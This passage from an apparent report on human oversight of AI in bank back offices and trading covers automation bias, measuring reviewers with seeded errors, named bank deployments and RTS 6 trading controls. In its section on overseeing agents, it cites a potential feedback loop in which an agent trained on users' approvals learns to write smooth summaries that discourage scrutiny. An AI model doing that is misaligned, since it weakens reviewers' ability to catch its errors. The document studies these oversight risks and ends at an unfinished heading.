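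*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Incorrect AI advice misled 9.0 per cent of the public and 3.9 per cent of the cadets. The experiment tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they notice a problem when the AI gives no warning, as an analyst must when a reconciliation system fails to flag a break.

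Experts also make these errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, automation bias occurred in about 7 per cent of cases, although AI support improved their performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it may have made it more severe, because the pathologists' answers moved closer to the AI's wrong ones.

For its calculations a bank needs the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer catches. Even with a bias rate of 7 per cent, this can be far below 93 per cent, because the pathology study counted errors that people would probably not have made without the AI. If an analyst would have missed a wrong account number anyway, her miss doesn't count as automation bias, but the money still goes to the wrong account. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning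 conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted in a paper. Analysts who can check an output against a confirmation should do much better, because peer reviewers judge a long argument and often can't compare it with a source.

Staff may show less automation bias when the task is part of their own job. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies without evidence of bias used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check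 the AI's output. An analyst does have an incentive to check, unless her manager rewards her mainly for clearing the queue.

Adding a human reviewer can also make an accurate system less accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on judicial decisions, cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. A reviewer can't look up someone's future behaviour but can usually look up the right value for a trade ticket, so the result is a better argument against human review of forecasts than of extracted fields.

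Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated baggage scans for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. In the earlier example with 10,000 confirmations, about half the records in the review queue were faulty, compared with 2.2 per cent of those the bank released. If the effect carries over to documents, analysts will catch a smaller share of errors in the random sample of released records than in the queue. A more accurate model would reduce the share caught in the sample further, because its errors would be rarer.

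How carefully reviewers check also depends on how accurate they think the system is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked 40 briefs for a client. When they believed the error rate was 3 per cent but it was actually 30 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. When they knew the true rate, they always looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, so this is weak evidence about people, but an analyst told by a vendor that a product is 99 per cent accurate could plausibly check less too.

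The London pop-up is only one example of the problem of warning volume. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept reminders in a clinical computer system as the number per patient visit rose. A bank that adds a warning for every small doubt may therefore make its staff less likely to act on the few that matter.

### Why overseeing agents may weaken the overseer

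The experiments above test people at one point in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people get worse at supervising AI agents over time, because the work weakens the abilities it requires.

The paper argues that developers can't list everything an agent might do, so testing before release can't cover every failure, and someone has to watch the agent as it works. That person faces a fast stream of plans, tool calls and requests for permission. She approves so many harmless requests that she stops reading them, which the paper calls approval fatigue. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so her skill and her sense of what is normal decline. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better the system works, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times she has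 to take over.

In a back office, an analyst might spend two years approving an AI agent's explanations of cash breaks. When a custodian changes how it reports fees and causes a kind of break the agent hasn't handled before, she has to trace the cause herself, which she may not have done from start to finish since the agent was introduced.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

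Their position paper contains no new experiment. Its best-supported claim is that skill and attention decline, for which they cite decades of work on automation and recent studies of AI users. Some of the recent evidence is thin, including developers' own accounts of supervising coding agents and a study of brain activity in people writing essays, which they call initial evidence. They reason that the feedback loop could happen, and label it "potential". It also depends on how the firm gets its model. If nobody trains the agent on the bank's approvals, the bank's analysts may still be tired, but their approvals won't affect what the agent learns.

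The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for users to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out. None of the studies the paper relies on followed finance staff through several years of supervising agents. A bank that wants to know whether its analysts are getting worse has to measure their performance repeatedly.

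### How a firm can measure its reviewers

The most direct test is to insert errors on purpose. The bank changes a value in some correct AI outputs, mixes them into the normal queue and counts how many the analysts catch. It has to keep a list of the altered records and stop any that an analyst approves from reaching the booking system.

Suppose analysts find 38 of 50 seeded errors. The detection rate is 38 ÷ 50, or 76 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is about

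1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 50) = 0.118,

or 12 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. In the earlier example, where 763 faulty records a day reach the analysts and 191 don't, a detection rate of 76 per cent lets about 374 faulty records through. At the ends of the range, the figure would be about 283 or 466. To reduce the margin to five points, the bank would need about 280 seeded errors.

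An overall catch rate can also hide a serious weakness. The 50 errors might consist of 30 wrong amounts, of which analysts found 28, and 20 wrong settlement accounts, of which they found ten. Analysts would then be catching 93 per cent of the wrong amounts but only half of the wrong accounts, which may cost more. With only 20 account errors, the margin of error on the 50 per cent rate is about 22 percentage points, so the bank should seed more of them before drawing conclusions about individual analysts.

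The seeded errors have to resemble the model's real ones. An account number with a letter in the middle is too easy to catch, while a valid account that belongs to another fund of the same client is a good test. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on financial documents, shows how to make realistic cases. Experts first collected errors common in real documents, and a language model then inserted similar ones. The types varied by document, such as conflicting clauses in contracts and wrong units or inconsistent dates in research reports. Even so, *Counting the Bandages* warns that seeded errors can overstate detection. They also make errors more common in the queue, which may keep analysts more alert than usual.

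Time per item is easier to record. An analyst who approves 500 confirmations in an eight-hour shift has less than 58 seconds for each, or under three seconds per field if she checks all 20. A manager can tell from this that she isn't checking every field against the document. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise for more complex cases. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adjust to any target. If the bank sets a minimum of two minutes per record, some analysts will leave the record open for two minutes, then approve it.

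Many firms will already have the override rate, the share of AI proposals that reviewers change or reject. On its own, it is a poor measure of how well they review. The table shows two hypothetical teams that each review 1,000 proposals and never change a correct one.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 60 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 30% |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
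| Errors that get through | 2 | 42 |

Two teams can have the same override rate even if one team's model is wrong three times as often, because that team's analysts may approve most of the errors. Approving output without a real check is called rubber-stamping, and the override rate can't distinguish it from careful review of a good model. If the rate falls from 1.8 to 0.5 per cent over a year, the model may have improved or the analysts may have stopped reading. The bank can test which explanation is right by planting a known number of errors and counting how many the analysts catch.

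A high override rate is just as ambiguous. *Man and machine* reports a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and another in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, so some overrides were improvements. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses a harmful override, in which a lender refuses a loan that the model had correctly approved, and argues that such overrides can leave applicants from protected groups worse off than the model alone would have. Reviewers' habits also change while the model stays the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. A bank should therefore check samples of both overrides and approvals.

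The bank can estimate how many errors that nobody planted its reviewers catch by having a second analyst check the same records without seeing the first one's decisions. Suppose the first analyst finds 40 errors, the second finds 35, and 28 of those errors are the same. The first caught 28 of the 35 errors the second found, which suggests a detection rate of 80 per cent. The second caught 28 of the first's 40, or 70 per cent. The estimated total is 40 × 35 ÷ 28, or 50 errors. Together they found 47, so about three got past both.

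This estimate assumes that the two analysts miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for anyone to spot, or both analysts have learned the same wrong rule, the true total is higher than 50 and the estimate overstates both detection rates. The Revlon reviewers, for example, would have agreed with each other completely while finding no errors. For part of the sample, the second reviewer should therefore come from another team or work from a different record, such as the custodian's statement.

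The bank can also measure how much the AI's answer influences its analysts. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants saw eleven facts about a loan applicant and decided whether to approve the loan. They then received the AI's advice and could change their minds. An operations team could do this with a small share of confirmations, asking analysts to type the amount and account from the document before the AI's values appear. If analysts read an account correctly and then switch to the AI's wrong one, that is automation bias. If they misread it both times, the problem is the document or the training. The exercise also gives them practice at the work the AI has taken over.

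### What review does besides catching errors

Suppose a bank finds that its reviewers catch only 30 per cent of errors. It might still keep the reviewers, because review can also deter misconduct, preserve staff skills and make someone responsible.

The argument that human review deters fraud rests more on incentives than on measurements. A clerk who wants to send client money to her own account has to get it past a colleague. If the colleague would catch 30 per cent of such payments, and each check is independent, the chance of catching at least one of five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Few people would risk their job and liberty at those odds. Human review does not deter a model, which has no job to lose, but it can deter an employee who feeds the model a false document or changes its instructions. Deterrence can also matter where the AI closes small items by itself, because an employee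 who knows that nobody reviews breaks below $500 can keep each theft under that amount. Occasional random checks may provide much of this deterrence at a lower cost than reviewing everything, if staff can't predict them.

The argument about skill is weaker if review consists of clicking "approve". Mitchell and colleagues argue that long periods of passive approval help erode skill, and they recommend that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI. A bank that wants to keep people who can resolve difficult breaks would do better to have each analyst resolve some breaks from scratch than approve hundreds of the agent's resolutions.

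Responsibility depends on what the reviewer could have known and done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, under which an outcome must lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. It also says overseers need training on cases known to be wrong, and must be able to override the system without damaging their careers when their employer measures throughput. An approver with 58 seconds per record and no access to the client's chat doesn't meet these conditions. The bank can tell from her name on the approval whom to ask about a bad payment, but she could not realistically have prevented it. In the London case, the trader typed the wrong number and clicked through the warnings, yet the FCA and PRA fined the firm for missing limits, a badly designed pop-up and poor monitoring.

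## Where banks keep and where they reduce human review in operations

Banks describe what their AI agents do in far more detail than who checks the results. At BNY, a manager reviews each reply an agent drafts to a client about an unsettled transfer, and analysts at Deutsche Bank decide what happens to each trading alert. Goldman Sachs also keeps people involved, but its statements don't show whether those people approve every item or see only exceptions. JPMorgan has talked about agents that run for hours but hasn't said who would approve their work. The public accounts of these four deployments include some productivity claims, but no error rates and no measure of how often reviewers catch mistakes.

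### Four deployments compared

Goldman's agents use Anthropic's model Claude for trade accounting and client onboarding. Chief information officer Marco Argenti says in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that fixed rules already handle most of this work and the agents are meant for the rest. He says that if a bank processes hundreds of millions of transactions a day and 1 per cent don't fit the rules, it has thousands of exceptions. The number would actually be at least a million, which strengthens his case for automation.

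In trade accounting, the inputs are typically internal ledgers, counterparties' confirmations and bank statements, according to Indranil Bandyopadhyay of the research firm Forrester. In onboarding, they include passports and ownership records. Goldman's agents extract details from documents and make what Argenti calls "micro decisions within boundaries", such as whether to ask a client for another document. If a client and her spouse both own part of a company, for instance, the agent has to recognise that the spouse needs a separate identity check. If the agent misses this, the file still looks complete, and a reviewer who reads only the file will not notice the missing check.

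Bandyopadhyay says Goldman has a human in the loop, which strictly means that a person approves each output. But he also says Claude lets analysts focus on "exceptions and final decisions". So an analyst might approve every client file or see only those the agent couldn't finish, and neither he nor Argenti says which. American Banker describes the project as a plan and gives no launch date or volume. Argenti says the same people can handle "five to ten times the cases" with agents, but he cites no measurement.

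Bandyopadhyay also argues that trade accounting suits AI because software can verify many of the outputs, for instance by comparing a settlement amount with the ledger. Such a comparison works well for catching documents the model has misread, but less well for resolving a reconciliation break, where the ledger and the custodian's statement already disagree and the ledger itself may be wrong.

In October 2026, Goldman updated its guidance to limit advanced AI coding tools to engineers and its quantitative specialists, according to NDTV's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. Traders had used the tools to build their own aids for work such as monitoring client flows. These tools are separate from the accounting agents, and the story doesn't show that Goldman has pulled back from those.

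BNY, a large custodian bank, calls its AI agents digital employees. In InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026), chief executive Robin Vince says that such an agent has its own login, can work in the bank's systems and has daily tasks. A human manager trains it, does quality control and gives it something like a performance review. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) gives an example from a Microsoft case study. If a client in Hong Kong writes during the New York night to ask why a transfer is still unsettled, the agent can look up the records and prepare an answer, which a human manager checks before BNY sends it.

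That is human-in-the-loop review of an outgoing message. Vince's "quality control" is less specific, since a manager could approve everything or read only a sample. CIO Dive says only that the digital employees carry out tasks "with oversight". None of these accounts shows whether an agent may correct a record or release a payment before a person approves it. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build*, BNY had more than 400 AI-enabled solutions on its internal platform, Eliza, by November 2026. One agent described in detail is therefore a poor guide to how all of them are reviewed.

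PYMNTS also reports that BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80 per cent. The number of open cases depends on how many arrive and how long each stays open. If 1,000 arrive each day and take five days to close, 5,000 are open at any time. If an agent gathers the records immediately and the average falls to one day, only 1,000 are open. That is an 80 per cent drop, even if a manager still reads every reply. The backlog would fall just as much if the agent closed cases too early, so the number of clients who had to reopen cases would be a more useful figure.

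dbSherpa is Deutsche Bank's AI system for trade surveillance, in which compliance staff look for market abuse such as spoofing (placing orders that the trader doesn't intend to fill). According to Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026) in *The Banking Brief*, when the surveillance system raises an alert, some agents collect trading records, market data and messages, and another writes a commentary. A "critic" agent questions the output several times before it goes to an analyst, who decides whether to escalate or close the alert. Ordinary software handles tasks with a fixed answer, such as arithmetic. The bank says the system processes millions of messages and trades a day, which suggests that it is in production.

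The analyst still makes the decision, but she starts from a commentary that may already favour one answer. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to worry about this. The critic agent may not help much if it runs on Google's Gemini, the model behind most of the system, because it could then make the same mistakes as the first agent.

Deutsche Bank says dbSherpa helped cut false positives by 25 per cent. Suppose the old system raised 1,000 alerts, of which 20 were genuine. Cutting the 980 false ones by a quarter spares analysts 245 investigations. If the new system also missed two of the genuine alerts, the bank could still truthfully report 25 per cent fewer false positives. To rule this out, someone has to investigate a sample of the cases that no longer raise an alert. Having fewer alerts also reduces human review, even if the bank keeps its rule that a person decides every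 alert.

The least is known about JPMorgan. The Asian Banker reports that its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has spoken about deploying agents in 2026 that can run autonomously for hours. He also said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. The reported plan doesn't specify what the agents would read, what they could change or who would approve their work, and it includes no measured results.

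An AI agent can take too many steps in a long run for a person to review each one properly. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds for four hours takes 1,440 steps. Reading them at five seconds each would take two hours, and five seconds is too short to judge whether a step was right. A bank could instead require approval at certain points, such as before the agent writes to a ledger or contacts a client. If approval comes only at the end, the reviewer needs a way to test the result without retracing the whole run.

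### Which tasks a person still approves

At the Swiss bank UBS, AI agents can execute trades and money transfers once a financial adviser has approved the transaction, according to InvestmentNews. Because the approval comes before the agent acts, it can't catch an amount the agent then enters wrongly. Another control has to compare the executed transfer with the approved one.

In a fraud detection case study in the FSB's June draft, people approve every rule that an AI agent proposes. The Asian Banker reports that the bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day, far too many for people to read. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and, according to the case study, helped cut fraud losses by more than 20 per cent in half a year. Approving rules is a good use of people's time here because the team can test a proposed rule on past transactions to see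 which it would have stopped.

The clearest figure for review by exception comes from *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), in which McKinsey says it would expect risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of agents' runs in banking customer onboarding. It doesn't name a bank that does this.

| Type of review | Tasks with public evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides each item | BNY's replies about unsettled transfers; Deutsche Bank's surveillance alerts; UBS transactions before an agent executes them | How long reviewers spend and how many errors they catch |
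| A person sees only exceptions | No named deployment here; McKinsey expects it in customer onboarding | Which banks do this with generative AI, and how they select the exceptions |
| No one reviews individual items | Trades and messages that raise no alert at Deutsche Bank; card payments that pass the approved fraud rules | How many problems get through |
| Type of review not shown | Goldman's trade accounting and onboarding; JPMorgan's long-running agents; most of BNY's digital employees' tasks | Who approves what, and when |

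The tasks in the third row never had item-by-item review. Deutsche Bank's older surveillance software searched messages for suspicious phrases, and nobody read the ones it didn't flag. None of these deployments is documented as replacing a person's approval of each item with a generative AI system acting alone. Such cases may well exist, since banks have little reason to publicize removing a control.

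The agents whose work is reviewed item by item collect records and draft text. A person then decides what leaves the bank or what happens to an employee under suspicion, and a draft reply is easy to discard. Public accounts give much less detail about tasks in which an agent corrects the books itself, although those are the tasks for which a bank would most need to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing exceptions.

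### What the adoption surveys count

Surveys can show how common AI agents are, but most don't measure how much the agents may do alone. The widely quoted figure that 52 per cent of financial firms are piloting or using agents comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The centre surveyed 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions between October 2025 and January 2026, and 37 per cent of these firms had about 50 employees or fewer. Adoption was 57 per cent among fintechs and 45 per cent among traditional institutions, so the lower figure is a better guide to banks.

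Firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that those more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. A firm counts towards the 52 per cent whether its agent drafts emails for approval or closes cash breaks by itself.

The Bank of England and the FCA published their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86 per cent of the 196 respondents used AI. Of the firms that answered questions about agents, 80 per cent had deployed them, mostly to recommend actions while people made the decisions and carried them out. Only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to make high-impact decisions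 such as executing trades or starting payments.

According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so 2 per cent is about two firms. The figure is a share of firms, and the share of AI systems that act alone may be different. The ten respondents with the most systems had 43 per cent of all those reported, and 62 per cent of those that mattered most to the firms or their customers. If one of the two firms is among those ten, its agents could handle a lot of work.

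The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted AI uses across 118 firms. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 2 per cent of those uses made fully autonomous decisions. Another 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including older statistical models, and most of the uses were of low importance to the firm. The 2026 survey also gives a figure of 2 per cent, but as a share of firms rather than AI uses, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same. The published summaries of the 2026 survey don't give a new figure for uses.

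The finding on trades and payments is probably the most informative for trading firms. It suggests that in 2026 most UK firms had agents but few intended to let them move money or securities. It doesn't cover the steps in between, such as matching confirmations or correcting a settlement date, though many back-office decisions about human review concern those steps.

### Why staffing figures don't show whether review has gone

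McKinsey estimates that 50 to 60 per cent of a typical bank's full-time staff have some connection with operations, according to Banking Exchange's *McKinsey reports banks are poised to gain most from agentic AI*. Job cuts among these staff would not show that banks had stopped checking AI's work, because a bank can cut the staff who type in trades and keep everyone who checks them. A bank could also stop checking without cutting any staff.

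The staffing data are mixed. Mousavizadeh and Ayles, whose firm Evident ranks banks on AI, report that eight of the top ten banks in its index kept or increased their headcount in 2025. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said his bank had displaced people because of AI and offered them other jobs. In the Cambridge survey, 13 per cent of firms reported job losses from AI over the previous three years, and the same share reported gains. Twenty-four per cent expected a net reduction in roles by 2030.

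Nearly half of banks and insurers in a Capgemini survey cited by CIO Dive were creating roles to supervise AI agents. These roles don't show how much human review there is, since a supervisor might approve every item or look at a dashboard once a day.

Productivity claims have the same problem. Suppose an onboarding analyst handles 40 cases in an eight-hour day, spending ten minutes on each collecting documents and two judging them. If an agent does all the collecting, she can handle 240 cases a day, six times as many, still with two minutes to judge each. At the top of Argenti's range, she would handle 400 and have 72 seconds for each. The bank can say in both cases that a person approves every client, although in the second she has to judge faster than before. Few banks publish how long judging takes, so readers can't tell from a productivity figure alone whether that time has been cut.

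Banks may not know how much they have gained from AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 75 per cent of firms perceived productivity gains in back-office and operations roles. But 55 per cent found it difficult to measure the value of their AI, as did 76 per cent of large institutions.

### The cost of reviewers

The number of items to review is growing because agents can produce drafts and proposed corrections much faster than people can read them. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England in February that generative AI and agents were straining traditional controls. These participants have an interest in lighter controls, but the arithmetic supports their claim. If a bank's agents propose ten times as many corrections and a person must approve each one, the bank needs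 ten times as much reviewing time, or its reviewers must spend less time on each correction.

The most quoted figure on the cost of human oversight comes from McKinsey, which estimates that oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running an AI agent that performs a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text for which AI suppliers charge, frequently make up only 20 to 25 per cent. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB repeats the figure and warns that it will differ between workflows. McKinsey attributes its cost estimates to its own analysis and doesn't publish the data behind this one.

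The figure also leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. In another McKinsey example, an agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises this to between $15,000 and $20,000. The variable cost is therefore about $5,000 for every 2,500 customers. If oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of that, it would cost about $3,500 to $3,750, or between 23 and 38 per cent of the total cost for the first 2,500 customers, which is still substantial but much lower than the headline figure.

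A bank can save money without removing human review. McKinsey describes an illustrative account opening that involves five to seven AI agents, overseen by two to four teams of people. It estimates that the cost per customer could still fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30. It recommends that firms reduce exceptions and simplify reviews. A simpler review of a trade break could show the analyst the two conflicting records side by side, with the source of each number, so that she doesn't have to open four systems to find them.

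Rising token costs may also make some banks less inclined to cut human review. The Standard's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* (2026), a Reuters report from November, quotes a McKinsey partner as saying that agents communicate with each other and "tokens quickly add up". McKinsey warns in its banking review that spending on tokens could easily reach 20 per cent of a bank's total labour costs. Oversight would then be a smaller share of an agent's running costs, even though reviewers cost as much as before. Banks that judge review by its share of costs would see less reason to cut it, although its value had not changed.

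A cost share leaves out the losses that a review prevents, so it can't show whether the review is worth doing. McKinsey's figure is also about customer service, where a typical mistake might be a wrong answer about a fee. Mistakes in trade operations can cost far more, so a bank shouldn't use this figure to decide how many settlement instructions to review.

### Shorter settlement cycles

Settlement deadlines limit how long a trade can wait for human review. Since 28 May 2024, most US securities trades have settled one business day after the trade, down from two. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland plan to make the same change on 11 October 2027.

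For an institutional trade to enter the US central depository's overnight settlement run, the client or its agent has to affirm the details, meaning it accepts them as correct. The deadline was 11.30 a.m. New York time on the day after the trade under the two-day cycle, and is now 9 p.m. on the day of the trade. Firms therefore have five hours to repair a mismatch in a share trade made at the 4 p.m. close, down from 19 and a half. A trade that misses the deadline can still settle on time, but the firms have to arrange the delivery separately, which takes more work and usually costs more.

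The five hours fall at a bad time for clients abroad, because 9 p.m. in New York is 2 a.m. in London and, in summer, 9 a.m. in Hong Kong. A London asset manager that wants to repair a trade from the New York close needs staff at night or a team in another time zone. An agent can work on the mismatch at any hour, but this helps little if the correction then waits for a manager who starts at eight. This is a reason to let agents fix some breaks alone, and it is stronger for firms with all their staff in one place than for a global custodian like BNY.

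Suppose a broker has 300 mismatched trades at the close and each takes an analyst ten minutes, or 50 hours of work in total. Under the old deadline, staff could work from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m. and from 7 a.m. to 11.30 a.m., so six analysts were enough. The new deadline leaves only the five evening hours, so the broker needs ten. If an AI agent finds the relevant messages and proposes a correction, and an analyst needs four minutes to check it, the work falls to 20 hours and four analysts can do it. Shorter settlement is therefore a good reason to have AI prepare corrections, but a weaker reason to stop having analysts approve them. US firms moved to one-day settlement in 2024, before agents were common in back offices, so it doesn't depend on unreviewed AI.

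The pressure is greatest just before the deadline. If those four analysts still have 60 trades open at 8.45 p.m., they have one minute for each. They can rush, approve the agent's corrections without reading them, or leave some trades for separate delivery the next day. A broker can set a rule for this in advance. It could let the agent correct a settlement date when both firms' chat records show the same one, and require a person to review any change to an account or a large amount, even if that trade then misses the overnight run. Without such a rule, the staff on shift will decide with a few minutes left, when approving everything is the quickest way to finish.

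## What replaces human approval when orders are sent automatically

If a client asked a broker to sell 500,000 shares and the broker sent one large order, other traders would see it and lower their bids. Instead, an algorithm divides the client's order, called the parent order, into 2,500 child orders of 200 shares and decides when to send each one and at what price. If a person spent ten seconds approving each child order, the approvals would take almost seven hours, longer than the New York trading day. Firms therefore stopped approving individual orders long before generative AI. The US broker Knight Capital had retired one order-splitting program by 2003.

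EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. ESMA also says that the rules on algorithmic trading still apply when a trader authorises orders before they go out, because a computer has chosen their details. A program that only tells a trader about an opportunity doesn't count as algorithmic trading, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade.

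People set limits in advance, software applies them to every order, and staff watch the overall activity. In the FSB's terms, this combines "human in command" with "human on the loop" and a kill switch.

### An order's path through the controls

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out these controls in detail. Before releasing an algorithm, a firm must test it outside its live systems to check that it does nothing unintended and keeps working in a stressed market. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also cap the algorithm's positions, its orders, and the number of securities it trades and venues it uses.

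Once the algorithm is live, each order must pass several pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block it before it reaches the market. One confirms that the trader has permission to trade the security. A price collar then blocks orders at unusual prices. If a share trades at $50 and the collar is 5 per cent, the software rejects an order to buy at more than $52.50 or sell at less than $47.50. Other controls cap an order's total value and the number of shares in it.

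Some controls apply to many orders together. A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends. An execution throttle switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times. An exposure limit blocks orders that would take a client, a desk or the whole firm above the amount it may put at risk.

| Control | Who applies it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and release | Developers test, and a designated person authorises release | Before the algorithm trades |
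| Permission, price collar and order size | Software | Before each order leaves, in a fraction of a second |
| Message limit and execution throttle | Software; only a designated person can restart a strategy after a throttle stops it | When the count reaches the limit |
| Exposure limit | Software | Before each order leaves |
| Live monitoring | Software raises alerts; the trader and an independent risk team respond | Alert within five seconds, then human reaction time |
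| Kill switch | A person usually decides, and software cancels the orders | Immediately after the person acts |
| Surveillance for market abuse | Software raises alerts, and staff investigate | Alerts by the start of the next trading day, or its end if the process is partly manual |

Some of these blocks are hard and others soft, as they were in Citi's 2022 error. ESMA recommends requiring a trader who overrides a soft block to do something active, such as re-entering the order's details, which is harder to do without thinking than clicking through a pop-up. A hard block must hold even if a colleague agrees to the order or the trader splits it into smaller ones.

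People still approve some individual orders. If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, RTS 6 requires the risk management function to verify it and a designated person to authorise it. The firm may override the block only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances.

### How much an algorithm can send before a person reacts

Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 100 orders a second, each worth $20,000. If a person needs 30 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and use the kill switch, the algorithm sends 3,000 orders worth a total of $60 million in that time. RTS 6 allows the alert to take up to five seconds, which could add another $10 million.

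A limit of $1 million per order would not block any of these orders, because each is 2 per cent of the limit. A message limit of 50 orders a second would halve the total to $30 million. An exposure limit of $10 million would stop the algorithm after 500 orders, or five seconds, before the person reacted.

This works only if the exposure limit counts orders as soon as they leave the firm, as RTS 6 requires for its pre-trade limits. If it counted only completed trades, and a quarter of the orders executed, the algorithm could send $40 million of orders in 20 seconds before its completed trades reached $10 million. A limit on net exposure, which subtracts sales from purchases, would be even less useful if the algorithm bought and sold equal amounts of different shares, because its net exposure would stay at zero while both positions grew.

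A very tight limit can also create risk. On a busy day, it might stop an algorithm that is working properly after it has bought shares but before it has sold the futures that protect the firm against a fall in share prices. A kill switch can leave the firm with the same exposure, since it cancels only orders that haven't executed. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to plan how they would manage the remaining orders and positions.

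### What the US and EU rules require of firms and their staff

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar platform, including those that give customers direct access.

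The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker above a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders with the wrong price or size and orders that look like duplicates. Other controls must block people from trading securities they aren't allowed to trade, and give surveillance staff immediate reports of executed trades.

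The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection can't raise the limits on its own orders. The rule lets a broker assign certain regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker, but the first broker remains responsible.

The US rule leaves more of the design to firms than RTS 6 does. It requires "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls, but doesn't mention a kill switch or specify how quickly an alert must appear. A broker could have every required control but set its limits too high to stop a serious error.

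The rule gives its clearest personal duty to the chief executive, who must certify each year that the controls comply. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, says in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that this certification is based on periodic tests of the controls. FINRA also requires staff to register if they design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms.

RTS 6 gives duties to more people. The trader in charge of an algorithm monitors it live, as does a risk team that doesn't report to the trader. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and must always be able to use the kill switch or reach someone who can. Each year the risk function writes a report on the firm's algorithms and controls, internal audit checks it, and senior management approves it. The firm must also record who made and who approved each material change to its trading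 software, and be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

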